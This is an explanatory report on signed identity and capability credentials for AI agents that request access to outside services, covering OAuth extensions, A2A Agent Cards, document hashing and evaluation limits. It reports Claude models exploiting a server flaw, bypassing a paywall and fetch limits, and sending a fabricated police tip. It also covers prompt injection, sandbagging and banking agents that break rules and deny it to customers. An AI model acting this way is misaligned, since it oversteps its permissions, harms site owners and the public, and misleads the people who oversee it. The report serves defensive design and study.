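# Verifiable capability credentials for AI agents that access outside services

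## Background: how an AI agent asks a service for access

An AI agent is software that works on a task with limited supervision by taking actions, such as calling tools or using websites. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that produces text, including commands that other software carries out. To finish a task, an agent often needs access to a service that someone else controls, such as an airline's booking system, a bank's payment service, or a hospital's records system. Whoever controls the service has to decide whether to grant that access.

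A verifiable capability credential is one proposed aid to that decision. It is a signed set of statements about the agent, such as which model it runs on, which tests it has passed and which tasks it handles badly. "Verifiable" means that the service can check who signed the statements and that nobody has altered them since, not that the statements are true. The credential's value depends on how carefully the signer examined the system, and on whether that same system is now asking for access.

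### One request from start to finish

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an agent that books a holiday. Suppose a user tells a travel assistant to find a flight to Lisbon for under 300 euros, buy it and enter it in the user's calendar. The *user* sets the task. The *operator*, here a travel company, runs the agent. The *model developer*, which may be a different company, trained the agent's language model. The *resource provider* controls the outside service or data that the agent needs to use. This task involves two resource providers, the airline and the company that hosts the calendar.

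One party can fill several of these roles. OpenAI and Anthropic both develop models and operate agents, and someone who runs a downloaded model on a home computer is both user and operator. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls the operator a "deployer" and points out that deployers can form chains, in which one company runs a system for a second company that modifies it and serves it to a customer.

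The operator's software sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools. The model returns structured text that specifies a tool call, such as a flight search with particular dates. The software turns that text into an ordinary web request and sends it to the airline, whose server can answer the request, refuse it, slow it down or require a log-in. The software adds the response to the model's input, and the model produces the next step. This repeats until the flight is in the calendar or the agent stops without finishing. Some agents operate a web browser instead of calling a search tool, and the airline then receives much the same traffic that a person's browser would send.

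The airline receives only the web request from the operator. The model, its instructions and its test records stay with the operator, and the airline learns about them only if the operator's software includes that information in the request. A user can write limits into the instructions, and an operator can block certain tools or sites, but South and colleagues call these controls one-sided because nobody communicates them to the service.

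### Who is asking, and what they may do

*Authentication* confirms an entity's identity, and *authorization* then determines what that entity may do. The flight search may need neither, while buying the ticket and writing to the calendar normally need both. Permission is separate from capability, so an agent authorized to buy a ticket can still misread the fare conditions.

Where a limit is enforced matters as much as the limit itself. The user could paste a credit card number into the agent's instructions and add "spend no more than 300 euros". That limit holds only as long as the model follows it, and an attacker may be able to override it with text planted on a web page. South and colleagues instead recommend authorizing the agent at a booking service that stores the card and enforces the limit itself.

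The machinery behind such arrangements has a few basic parts:

- A *token* is a string of data that a service issues after some check and accepts afterwards in place of repeating the check. Many are "bearer" tokens, which work for whoever holds them, like a cinema ticket.
- A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file or message. Changing one character changes the hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same one. A hash can therefore pin down exactly which version of a document, or of a model, a statement refers to.
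- A *digital signature* relies on a pair of keys. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other. The signer computes the signature from the message (in practice, from its hash) with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message.

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for giving an application limited access to an account without giving it the password. The travel company first registers its application with the calendar company. When the agent needs the calendar, the travel company's software sends the user to the calendar company's log-in page, where the user logs in and approves a stated scope, such as "add events". The calendar company returns a one-time code, which the travel company's software exchanges for an access token. The agent includes that token in its later requests. OpenID Connect adds authentication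 to OAuth 2.0. The application also receives an ID token, signed by the log-in provider, that records which user logged in, when, and for which application.

After this process, the calendar company knows which user consented, to which registered application, and for what, but not which model the application runs. The travel company could replace the model and the tokens would still work. South and colleagues propose extending both standards to include information about the agent, which is one of several ideas for giving agents their own identity records.

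### Model, system and instance

Even if a service asked which AI was requesting access, it would have to specify whether it meant a model, a system or an instance. Chan and colleagues distinguish these three, which people often conflate in everyday talk. In their example, GPT-4 is a *model*, and ChatGPT is a *system* that could use GPT-4 or the older GPT-3.5 behind the same interface. One person's chat session with ChatGPT is an *instance*, with its own user and history.

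Two instances of the same system can behave quite differently. Their users may have given them different instructions, an attacker may have hijacked one of them, or one may be malfunctioning. The airline is always dealing with an instance, while a developer's published test results describe a model or a system as it stood when the developer tested it.

### What services have to go on now

An API (application programming interface) is the part of a service meant for other software to use. An *API key* is a string that the resource provider issues to a registered customer, who attaches it to each request. The provider uses the key to identify whom to bill and whom to cut off. Chan and colleagues note that such keys usually identify a user or a device, and only within one service. The airline's key and a hotel's key for the same agent are unrelated, so a record of trouble at the hotel is not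 linked to the agent's key at the airline. The key also does not show whether a simple script or a frontier model is sending the requests.

*User accounts* keep one user's activity apart from another's. When an agent logs in with a person's account, the login identifies only the person, so the service may treat the agent as if it had the person's abilities. South and colleagues give a hypothetical case from telemedicine. A physician's agent logs in to a patient portal with basic credentials, and the portal opens every record to it, as it would for the physician, including a video assessment by a specialist. The agent handles only text, so it produces a diagnosis without the video. It appends a standard caveat that it did not use all available information, but the physician overlooks the caveat. The account had every permission it needed, but the portal had no information that the agent could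 not process video. With that information, the portal could have flagged the recording for a human to review.

An *IP address* is the network address to which the service sends its reply. It may indicate whether a request comes from a data centre or a household connection, and a site can block it. But many operators rent machines from the same cloud companies, and an agent's address can change from one day to the next. If an operator publishes the addresses its agents use, a site can confirm the operator, but not which model is running or what the user told it to do.

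The *user-agent string* is a line of text in a web request in which the sending software names itself. (The term is older than AI agents and originally meant a browser.) Of these signals, it comes closest to identifying which AI is calling, but it is also the easiest to fake because the sender writes it. Any program can send the string of a common browser or of a well-known AI company's bot. Chan and colleagues likewise point out that when requests include an AI system's name, an attacker can mimic it.

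Sites nonetheless build rules on those names. A *robots.txt* file is a text file, published at a fixed address on a site, that lists which named bots may fetch which pages. South and colleagues give the example of a site that bans everything using the name GPTBot, an OpenAI crawler. The file cannot enforce these rules, so it works only on software whose makers choose to follow it and to use an honest name. It also distinguishes visitors only by name, so a careful agent and a reckless one from the same company get the same treatment.

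Some servers also reject requests based on the name the agent gives. *The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) reports small, informal tests run over two days in September 2026 with Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. CNN's server returned an error code to a request labeled as coming from Claude and a normal page to an ordinary request. One site tested over two days is weak evidence about the web at large, but the result suggests that blocking by name gives agents an incentive not to identify themselves honestly.

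Other sites ignored the label and tested for automation directly. Booking.com's firewall answered a direct request with a bot challenge, and the Financial Times, The Economist and Quora challenged an ordinary script in the same way. Such challenges, like the CAPTCHA puzzles that ask people to pick out traffic lights, separate humans from machines but do not distinguish one machine from another. Saxton also found that Claude Code checks each site's name against a blocklist that Anthropic maintains. For some sites, including Reddit and the BBC, it refused before sending any request, so those sites had no way of knowing about the refusal.

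### The October 2026 incidents

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude models on other people's websites during tests and internal work. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their own page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and did not name the organisations, partly at their request. However, enough detail about two cases has become public to show some of what the sites could detect about their visitor.

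In one case, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the tip form. Its message began, "I may have information regarding this case," and described a sighting that never happened.

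Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was in the website's records, marked as spam, and that nobody had forwarded it to the police. The spam mark did not identify the sender. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the submission in its own test logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. Until then, the department did not know that the incident had happened, that a language model had written the tip, or whose model it was.

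The other case involves vote counts in Georgia, which the state publishes for a fee. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026), relaying reports by Axios and the Guardian, describes how an old version of a state agency's website issued access tokens to visitors. While working on an internal statistics project, Claude requested a token without being asked to and used it to query the paid dashboard. It reached only aggregate counts, not individual voter records. The token was genuine and nothing looked wrong from the server's side, but the token carried no information about its holder except that the holder had asked for it.

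Some sites may have known more. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) mentions that the operator of da.gd, one of the link-shortening services, contacted Anthropic, which suggests that something led the operator to Anthropic. However, Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing its own transcripts.

Better identification would have fixed part of this. With a reliable name on the tip, the police could have called Anthropic in July. But the name "Claude Haiku 4.5" would not by itself have warned them that the model might make up a sighting. They would also have needed to know how the model behaves. Fortune quotes the company as saying that most of the incidents are forms of "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. An agency that sells data through a dashboard would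 want to know this about a visitor, but no API key, network address or user-agent string conveys it.

Anyone who wanted to know this would also have to trust whoever reported it. The Philadelphia police could confirm the false tip from their own records, but for the incidents as a whole, as Rijo observes, Anthropic wrote the report, did the investigation and made the product. A service deciding whether to admit an agent would face the same difficulty with every request. It would have to work out what it could learn about the agent's model and abilities, and how far it could rely on that information.

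## How an agent's identity record can point to documentation

Information about the model behind an agent belongs naturally in the agent's *identity record*, the machine-readable data that identifies the agent to others. This record can be a token, a card or a web document. Researchers and standards groups have proposed several such records since 2024, but most leave little room for documentation of the model.

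### An ID as a container

Chan and colleagues treat an AI system's ID as a container for an *identifier* and *attributes*. The identifier is a unique string for one instance, and the attributes are any information relevant to that instance. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one plane and lets regulators find its maintenance and incident history.

The identifier is assumed to have the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. A travel assistant's ID might be `travel-assistant:8c1f`, where all of the assistant's sessions share the first half and each has its own second half. The system half is the natural place to attach documentation. The instance half would let an airline report or block one hijacked session without blocking the others.

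Attributes can cover an agent's behaviour (earlier incidents), its properties (test results), its context (the operator's standing instructions) and its relationships to other instances. They can also differ in scope. An incident list could cover one session, all of one user's sessions, the version of GPT-4 dated 9 April 2024, or every version of GPT-4. A service needs the scope of an empty list to interpret it.

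Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that operators start by including or linking to a system card, a database of incidents associated with the system, and the IDs of ancestor and descendant instances. A *system card* is a developer's document describing an AI system and its tests, limits and safeguards. The ancestor and descendant IDs would help if, for example, a user told an agent to run a phone scam and the agent started sub-agents, perhaps with several AI companies, to make the calls. If each sub-agent's ID contained a link to its ancestor's ID, investigators could trace a single call back to the original agent and its user.

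The operator's software would send the ID with each request to a service. Chan and colleagues did not define field names or a file format, so others would have to turn their framework into something software can read. They recommend limited experiments in settings such as financial transactions, and would still let agents without IDs use services.

### The Agent-ID token

South and colleagues, whose co-authors include Alan Chan, fit a similar idea into OpenID Connect. Their design has three tokens:

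- The *user's ID token* is the one that OpenID Connect already provides, unchanged.
- The *Agent-ID token* carries information about the agent. It can be as small as a unique identifier or as rich as full system documentation, with the agent's capabilities, its limitations and its relationships to other AI systems.
- The *delegation token* authorizes the agent to act for the user. The user signs it, and it contains the limits on the task, an expiry time or a way to revoke it, and references to the other two tokens.

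The user first logs in with a log-in provider and registers the agent there, which the agent's vendor could do in the background when it creates the assistant. The user then issues the delegation token. Before granting access, the airline checks that this token refers to a valid user token and a properly issued Agent-ID token.

Documentation belongs in the Agent-ID token. South and colleagues suggest that the delegation token could refer to the Agent-ID token by its hash. If the documentation is inside the Agent-ID token, any edit changes the hash, so the user's delegation no longer matches and the user must sign a new one. If the Agent-ID token contains only a link, the operator can rewrite the linked page without changing either token.

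South and colleagues also suggest embedding a W3C Verifiable Credential, a standard format for signed claims, in the Agent-ID token. A service that supports only OpenID Connect could process the token as usual, and one that also supports Verifiable Credentials could read the credential inside it. All of this is optional in their design, and they define no field for documentation.

### Three concrete formats

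*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) extends the ID token with mandatory entries for the agent's type, model, provider and instance. The model's version and `agent_capabilities`, a list of short labels, are recommended but not required. The log-in server can offer an address that returns a description of each label. Another entry, `agent_attestation`, is for signed evidence about the running software.

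OIDC-A has no field for a link to documentation. A service could look up the system card from the model's name, but only if the name is precise, and the specification's examples are as broad as "gpt-4". The provider field is also ambiguous. Nagabhushanaradhya defines the provider as the organisation that creates, trains, deploys "and/or" hosts the agent, so the field could name either the travel company or the developer of its model. OIDC-A is one author's proposal and not an adopted standard, although its subtitle is "A Standard Extension".

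The *Agent Card* has much wider support. It is part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different makers hand tasks to one another. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires an agent that accepts tasks to publish a card describing itself, normally at a fixed location on its server. The card must list the agent's `skills`, each with a name, a description and some tags, and it can include example requests. The mandatory `capabilities` field instead covers features of the protocol, such as whether the agent can stream its results.

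The card has an optional field for documentation, `documentationUrl`, but none for the model. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* lists the fields of an earlier version, which also include the link but nothing for the model. An operator could use the link to point to a system card. But the specification describes the linked content only as "additional documentation about the agent", and the link in its sample card, for an imaginary route planner, appears to lead to instructions for programmers. A program therefore cannot determine in advance what kind of document the link leads to. The card's skills are also hard to process automatically. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, points out that they have no standard meanings, so matching a task to an agent still takes a language model or a hand-made table.

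A more basic limitation is that the Agent Card describes the agent offering a service, not the agent using it. If an airline ran a booking agent over A2A, the traveller's agent would read the airline's card, but the airline would not receive one in return. The traveller's agent needs a card only if it accepts tasks itself. A2A allows extensions, so a group of companies could agree on one for model documentation, but they would also have to agree on how a visiting agent presents that documentation.

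*OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) proposes that an application use as its ID the web address of a document that describes it, so that it need not register with each service beforehand. The service's log-in server fetches the document, checks that the ID written inside it matches the address, and reads details such as the application's name, logo and public keys. If the fetch fails, the server should normally stop the authorization.

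The ID therefore already points to a document, and services would already have the software to retrieve it. But none of the fields that Parecki and Smith discuss concerns an AI model. The closest is `client_uri`, which holds the address of a general web page about the application. They also recommend that servers read no more than 5 kilobytes of the document, roughly 800 words of English, so a full system card would have to be stored elsewhere.

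| | OIDC-A token | A2A Agent Card | Client ID Metadata Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Agent requesting access | Agent offering a service | Application requesting access |
| Model name | `agent_model`, mandatory | None | None in the draft |
| Model version | `agent_version`, recommended | None (`version` is the agent's own) | None in the draft |
| Organisation | `agent_provider`, mandatory | `provider`, optional | Domain name in the ID |
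| Abilities | `agent_capabilities`, recommended | `skills`, mandatory | None in the draft |
| Documentation | None | `documentationUrl`, optional | Only a general page, `client_uri` |
| Signed evidence | `agent_attestation`, recommended | `signatures` on the card, optional | `software_statement`, optional |
| Standing, late 2026 | One author's proposal | Stable specification in use | Working-group draft |

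A2A is the only one of these with a finished specification. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), version 1.0, the first stable version, was released in March 2026, more than 150 organisations back the protocol, and companies use it in finance, supply chains and mobile platforms. MuleSoft was still building to that version in November, when its *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) listed it for a new release. Operators can leave the documentation link blank, so wide use of A2A does not show that the link is widely used.

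The Client ID Metadata Document is a draft of the OAuth working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth. The July 2026 version is not yet a standard, and its text can still change. *Cross-Domain AuthZ Information sharing for Agents* (Diaconu, Yannuzzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding Verifiable Credentials to Client ID Metadata Documents so that an agent from one company can prove its authority to another company's server. The proposed credentials cover permissions, compliance and chains of delegation, but a credential in the same place could hold a signed statement about a model. The proposal is an individual draft that no IETF working group has adopted.

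### Copying, linking and hashing

Whatever the format, an operator can attach a document to a record by copying in the document's text, linking to the document, or providing both a link and the document's hash.

Suppose the travel company's assistant runs on a model called M-2. On 4 May the company publishes a very short system card:

> Runs on M-2. Reads text and images, not video. Chose the wrong fare in 3 of 200 test bookings.

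The company then signs an identity record for the assistant. Depending on the method, the record has one of these three endings (the hash is invented and shortened):

```
id:             travel-assistant:8c1f
operator:       Example Travel
issued:         4 May

COPY            card: "Runs on M-2. Reads text and images, not video.
                       Chose the wrong fare in 3 of 200 test bookings."

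LINK            card: (web address of the card)

LINK AND HASH   card: (web address of the card)
                card_sha256: 9c41...e07b
```

On 1 June the company moves the assistant to a newer model, M-3, which does worse on fares. It edits the card to show "M-3" and "9 of 200". The assistant still presents the record from May, which has not expired. The record's signature remains valid in all three versions because nobody has altered the record.

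| Method | What the airline reads in June | What the airline can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | M-2, 3 errors in 200 | Nothing wrong, though the text is out of date |
| Link | M-3, 9 errors in 200 | Nothing, not even that the text has changed |
| Link and hash | M-3, 9 errors in 200 | The card is not the one that the May record refers to |

With a plain link, the airline gets the right answer here only because the company edited the card honestly. If the company had deleted the sentence about fares, the airline would have had no warning. A signed A2A card has the same problem, because the signature covers the address in `documentationUrl` but not the page at that address.

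The hash reveals any edit to the card, but it can't show whether the edit fixed a typo or described a new model. An airline that finds a mismatch could ask for a new record or treat the agent as undocumented. Operators can help by giving each version of a card its own permanent address, so that the May record still leads to the May card, and by issuing a new record whenever they publish a new card.

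Hashing also needs a fixed file. A web page that includes today's date has a different hash every day. A data file's hash can also change with no change in meaning if a program reorders the fields or adds a space. To avoid this problem, software that follows the A2A specification puts a card into a standard form, with the fields in alphabetical order and no unnecessary spaces, before signing it or checking its signature. An operator could treat a machine-readable system card the same way.

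None of the three formats has a field for a document's hash, although people who design such records know the technique. South and colleagues use a hash to tie one token to another. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that agents use proof tokens, each of which contains the hash of the agent's identity token. Adding a hash next to `documentationUrl` would be a small change.

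Copying works best for short facts. In South and colleagues' telemedicine example, a single field for video support would have been enough. A copied fact is also available immediately, while a link adds a delay, can break, and lets the page's host see when a service looks it up. A sensible record might therefore include a few facts relevant to access, along with a link to the full card and a hash of it.

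Services also keep local copies of what they fetch, which adds further delay. The A2A specification recommends that a server label each version of its card with a tag, so that a client can ask whether the card has changed before downloading it again. The server can derive the tag from a hash of the card or from the card's `version` field. If the tag is based on `version` and an operator rewrites a skill without raising the version number, clients will keep the old card.

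### When the system behind the record changes

In the travel example the company changed both the model and the card, but Chan and colleagues report that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card. A link to that card would still have worked, and a hash would still have matched, even though the card described an older model. Showing which software is running requires separate evidence, called attestation.

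As a partial remedy, the card could name the exact version that OpenAI tested and the record could name the exact version in use, so that a service can compare the two. OIDC-A could carry the version in use, but a token with "gpt-4" and no version number would also satisfy the specification. In an Agent Card, `version` describes the agent as a whole, and the operator decides when to raise it. An operator that uses a general name to reach a model through the developer's API may not notice when the model is updated. Chan and colleagues suggest regular audits to check that attributes are still accurate.

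They also hold that the system identifier should change whenever the underlying model changes, as when ChatGPT moves from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. This makes drift visible, but it conflicts with how OAuth uses identifiers. Parecki and Smith advise applications to keep their ID stable, because a log-in server treats a new ID as a new application, which users may have to approve again. If a travel company put the model version in its ID and changed models every month, its customers could have to approve the application every month.

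Kasselman and colleagues offer a way to avoid this by separating the identifier from the credentials. In their draft, an agent keeps one identifier for as long as it exists and proves it with short-lived credentials that can carry further attributes. Their examples of attributes do not include the model version, but it would fit there. If the issuer confirms the version each time it issues a credential, and each credential lasts an hour, the information is never more than an hour old and the user's approval stays in place.

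*Fine-tuning* means training a model on extra data, such as a travel company's past bookings. Since this can change how the system behaves, Chan and colleagues would give the fine-tuned system its own identifier and a link to the original's. A service could then read the original card as background without assuming that its test results apply to the new system. Chan and colleagues would be more cautious about documenting the extra training data, because customers may expect the operator to keep it private. OIDC-A has no field for a parent model, so the operator has to choose between the original model's name, which hides the fine-tuning, and a new name, which breaks the connection to the original's documentation.

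Some agents switch between models during a task, perhaps using a cheap one to search for flights and a stronger one to pay. An OIDC-A token can name only one model. The operator lists all the models an agent might use, in `agent_models_supported`, only when registering the agent. An airline with access to that list would still not know which model produced a given request. Issuing a new token at every switch would solve this but would require many more tokens, and a strict reading of Chan and colleagues' rule would likewise change the system identifier in the middle of a session. It seems more practical to document all the models as one system, including how it chooses between them. A cautious airline would then set its rules according to the weakest model that could make the payment.

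Chan and colleagues propose giving an agent built from several others its own ID, with links to the IDs of its parts. This works if one operator runs the software that joins them. But if a user combines the outputs of two companies' agents on a home computer, neither company can see that a combined agent exists, so neither can give it an ID. For a combined agent, the delegation chain in OIDC-A records who passed authority to whom, when, and with what permissions, but not which model each agent runs. It may also omit an agent that supplied text without receiving any authority.

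Even a complete set of links would give the airline documentation only for the system's individual parts. If one agent reads web pages and another makes payments, text an attacker planted on a page can pass from the first agent to the second, and neither agent's card has to cover that risk. Whoever assembles the system would have to test the agents together and write a card for the whole system.

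## What "capability" means in a credential

A system card for the travel assistant would have to state what the assistant can do, most naturally under the heading "capabilities". But standards writers and security engineers already use that word to mean several different things. A service that confuses these meanings could mistake a signed spending limit for evidence of competence, or a list of message formats for a list of tasks the assistant does well.

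### Five meanings of one word

In everyday use, "capability" means *ability*. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a machine-learning system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". "Reliably" excludes a single lucky success, and "if it tried" separates what a system can do from what it usually does. For example, an agent that always declines to write a phishing email may still be able to write a good one. OIDC-A's `agent_capabilities` field comes closest to this meaning, but its short labels leave out how often the agent succeeds.

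In computer security, a capability is a *permission*. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) traces this usage to Dennis and Van Horn, who in the 1960s helped establish the idea that a program can hold, narrow and pass on authority. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. Its *capability token* is a signed piece of data that specifies the agent, who granted the authority, the service it applies to, and limits such as a budget and an expiry date. The usual alternative is an access control list, in which the service records who may do what. With capability tokens, each agent carries its own permissions, which suits agents that may exist for only an hour.

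In one example, a user planning a trip to Paris signs a token that gives a coordinating agent a $5,000 budget. That agent then signs a narrower token that gives a second agent $1,500 to reserve flights. The airline can follow the signatures back to the user and refuse the request if any token grants more than the one before it.

An *advertised skill*, such as an entry in the `skills` list of an A2A Agent Card, is an operator's description of what its agent offers. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* states that skills represent "the abilities of an agent" but calls them "largely a descriptive concept".

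The `capabilities` field on the same card means a *supported protocol feature*. A sample card from the Agentic AI Foundation describes an agent whose one skill is "Say hi." and whose capabilities are that it can stream its results but cannot send push notifications. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, uses the word in the same way. Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025) lists the optional features, among them `elicitation`, which means that the agent's software can put a question from the service to the user. (AI researchers use "elicitation" for the effort to draw out a model's abilities in a test.)

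In MCP the list comes from the visiting software, so it describes the agent that wants access. The software used to send the list once, when it connected. Model Context Protocol (2026) dropped that opening exchange in its July revision, and the software now sends the list with every request. In an Agentic AI Foundation example of the new format, the list is empty. An airline could conclude from this only that the software declares no optional features, and the agent could still be running on a frontier model.

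Finally, a *tendency* is what an agent usually does, whatever else it could do. One such tendency is the "persistence" Anthropic described after the October incidents, in which Claude worked around restrictions instead of stopping. None of the formats in the previous section has a field for tendencies, so the closest real example of a tendency claim is a measured rate.

In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) measured how often AI agents broke rules while handling customers' requests in a simulated bank. The agents were built on four openly downloadable models, and the rules paraphrased EU law. In the basic set-up, the agents broke a rule in 9.6% of conversations. The figure fell to 6.4% when the same model also reviewed each action before it took effect. In an exploratory check across all the set-ups, the agent denied the action to the customer in 26% of violations, so a rate computed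 from the conversations alone would have been too low.

A violation rate also mixes tendency with ability. The most common violation was a loan withdrawal outside the permitted path, under a rule that required the agent to count days since the customer signed. No set-up fixed this. An agent that miscounts the days will break the rule even if it tries to follow it, and a date calculator might help more than a stricter instruction.

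For the travel assistant, the five meanings might produce these statements (the figures are invented):

| Meaning | Real field or token | Statement about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | `agent_capabilities` in OIDC-A | Chooses the right fare in 197 of 200 test bookings |
| Permission | Capability token | May spend up to 300 euros until Friday |
| Advertised skill | `skills` in an Agent Card | Offers flight booking |
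| Protocol feature | `elicitation` in MCP | Can pass the airline's questions to the user |
| Tendency | No field | Works around a blocked page in 4% of tests instead of stopping |

### What a service needs to know

Protocol features matter for making the connection work, and the service can check a permission directly. The agent itself remains uncertain. The airline would want to know whether the agent is competent enough for the task, whether it could do serious harm, and whether text it reads could hijack it. A reassuring answer to one of these questions can make another more worrying, since an agent skilled enough to repair a booking system may also be skilled enough to break into one.

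An agent's competence depends mostly on how consistently it succeeds. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish success under given conditions from success across repeated trials, and note that the second often matters more. A booking agent, for example, usually gets one attempt, because a wrong ticket may not be refundable.

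A competent agent can also lack one ability that the task requires. In the telemedicine case from South and colleagues, the portal gave a text-only agent records that included a video. Suppose the agent had carried a credential that truthfully listed its abilities to read clinical notes, summarise histories and draft diagnoses. The portal would have opened the same records, because it was already treating the agent as able to do everything a physician can. Only the entry "cannot process video" would have made a difference, by prompting the portal to send the recording to a human.

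The agent produced a diagnosis rather than an error message, so the portal couldn't have detected the limitation by waiting for a failure. Overstating the limitation would have done little harm, because a physician would only have watched a video that the agent could have handled.

A credential that wrongly certifies an agent as unable to cause serious harm is dangerous, so the service needs to know the most the agent could do, including for a user who wants to cause damage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, therefore asks testers to put in about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would. It also acknowledges that a model's performance can always be improved in some way, so there is no clear point at which testers have done enough.

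What an agent can do depends partly on how much money is spent running it. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that agents solved more of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, as they used more money and tokens (here, the small chunks of text that a model processes). The gains were uneven, and on BOTS v1, a test of defensive investigation, the highest-scoring model did not cost the most to run. A statement that an agent cannot break into a server therefore means little unless it includes the budget used in testing.

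Attackers usually hijack an agent through *prompt injection*, planting text that the model treats as an instruction. In Wei and Xiong's example, a document contains the words "also copy Bob", which an agent might obey while handling someone's mail. Vulnerability to prompt injection is a tendency under attack. High ability does not protect against it, and a more capable agent can do more damage once hijacked. Wei and Xiong cite recent work arguing that agents may always fall for some injections, and conclude that the defence belongs in the authorization system. Subramanian and Sengupta likewise keep an agent's keys in a separate module, where the model never sees them and so cannot leak them.

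Permissions limit the damage a hijacked agent can do, but they don't prevent it. A hijacked travel assistant with a valid token for purchases up to 300 euros could still buy the wrong 290-euro ticket. The service also has some influence over the risk of hijacking. For example, an airline that shows customer reviews beside its fares exposes every visiting agent to text written by strangers.

### Why a test sets a floor but not a ceiling

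A service worried about harm would want a credential that certifies an upper bound on an agent's capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on AI capabilities but not upper bounds.

Suppose a laboratory gives the travel assistant's model 100 hacking exercises and the model solves 12. Barring leaked answers or lucky guesses, those 12 successes show that the model can solve such exercises with the tools, instructions and budget that the laboratory supplied. The 88 failures are harder to interpret because they come from one configuration and one effort to draw out the model's abilities. A better prompt or a second attempt might have produced more successes. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits how the abilities were elicited is a claim about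 a testing configuration.

The operator can also change the configuration after the test by adding tools, rewriting the instructions or fine-tuning the model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) raised an early version of this problem, noting that a model that passes today might later use newer models as tools. The laboratory can therefore sign "at least 12 in our set-up", but it has no grounds for signing "at most 12" for any other set-up.

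A model might also hide what it can do, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, explains mathematically why tests catch weakness more easily than concealed strength. Let *P*(*s*) be what an agent perceives given an input *s*, and let *E* turn that perception into a reply, so its behaviour is *E*(*P*(*s*)). If two inputs *s* and *s′* look the same to the agent, then *P*(*s*) = *P*(*s′*) and its replies must be the same. An examiner who can tell the inputs apart and knows they need different replies will notice the error. But an agent that perceives the difference can ignore it and answer as a weaker agent would.

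A test of behaviour alone therefore cannot detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. Asking the model more insistently doesn't help, and a more discerning examiner helps only if the imitation is imperfect. The proof concerns the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for doing a task but not sufficient. It shows that concealment is possible, not that any particular model does it.

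A developer's test score sets a floor on a model's ability because it records what someone got the model to do, but an operator who connects the same model to clumsy tools may get much less from it. The score therefore doesn't put an upper limit on the harm that an agent built on the model could do, and it doesn't guarantee the airline that the agent will be competent.

### How far the surrounding software moves a score

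A model's *harness* or *scaffold* is the software that runs it in a loop, supplies its tools and decides what text it sees. Reid and colleagues distinguish between the two terms, but many researchers use them interchangeably.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as web research and reading files. One harness was a plain loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and the other two added a separate planning step. On the harder of the two levels tested, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst harness.

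That figure excludes runs affected by a software defect, and counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The plain loop also had different tools, so planning may not explain the whole gap. This hardly matters for a credential, because an operator can change the tools as easily as the planning. The effect varied a lot by model and was only 6 points for GPT-5.5 at the same level. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness, but among the Anthropic models, the strongest gained the most from planning at the harder level.

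Programming tests show gaps of a similar size. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing bugs in existing software: 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced a minimal harness with Claude Code, which raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.88 to 52.33 on ProgramBench, a test of building whole programs from scratch.

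They also added components one at a time. Specialised helper agents raised the model's score by 5.91 points, while a component that compressed its working history lowered it by 4.86. On SWE-bench Pro, a fuller harness raised the weakest Qwen model's score by about 6 points but the strongest's by only 2.67. A tester therefore can't estimate every model's ceiling by adding the same amount, such as ten points, to its score.

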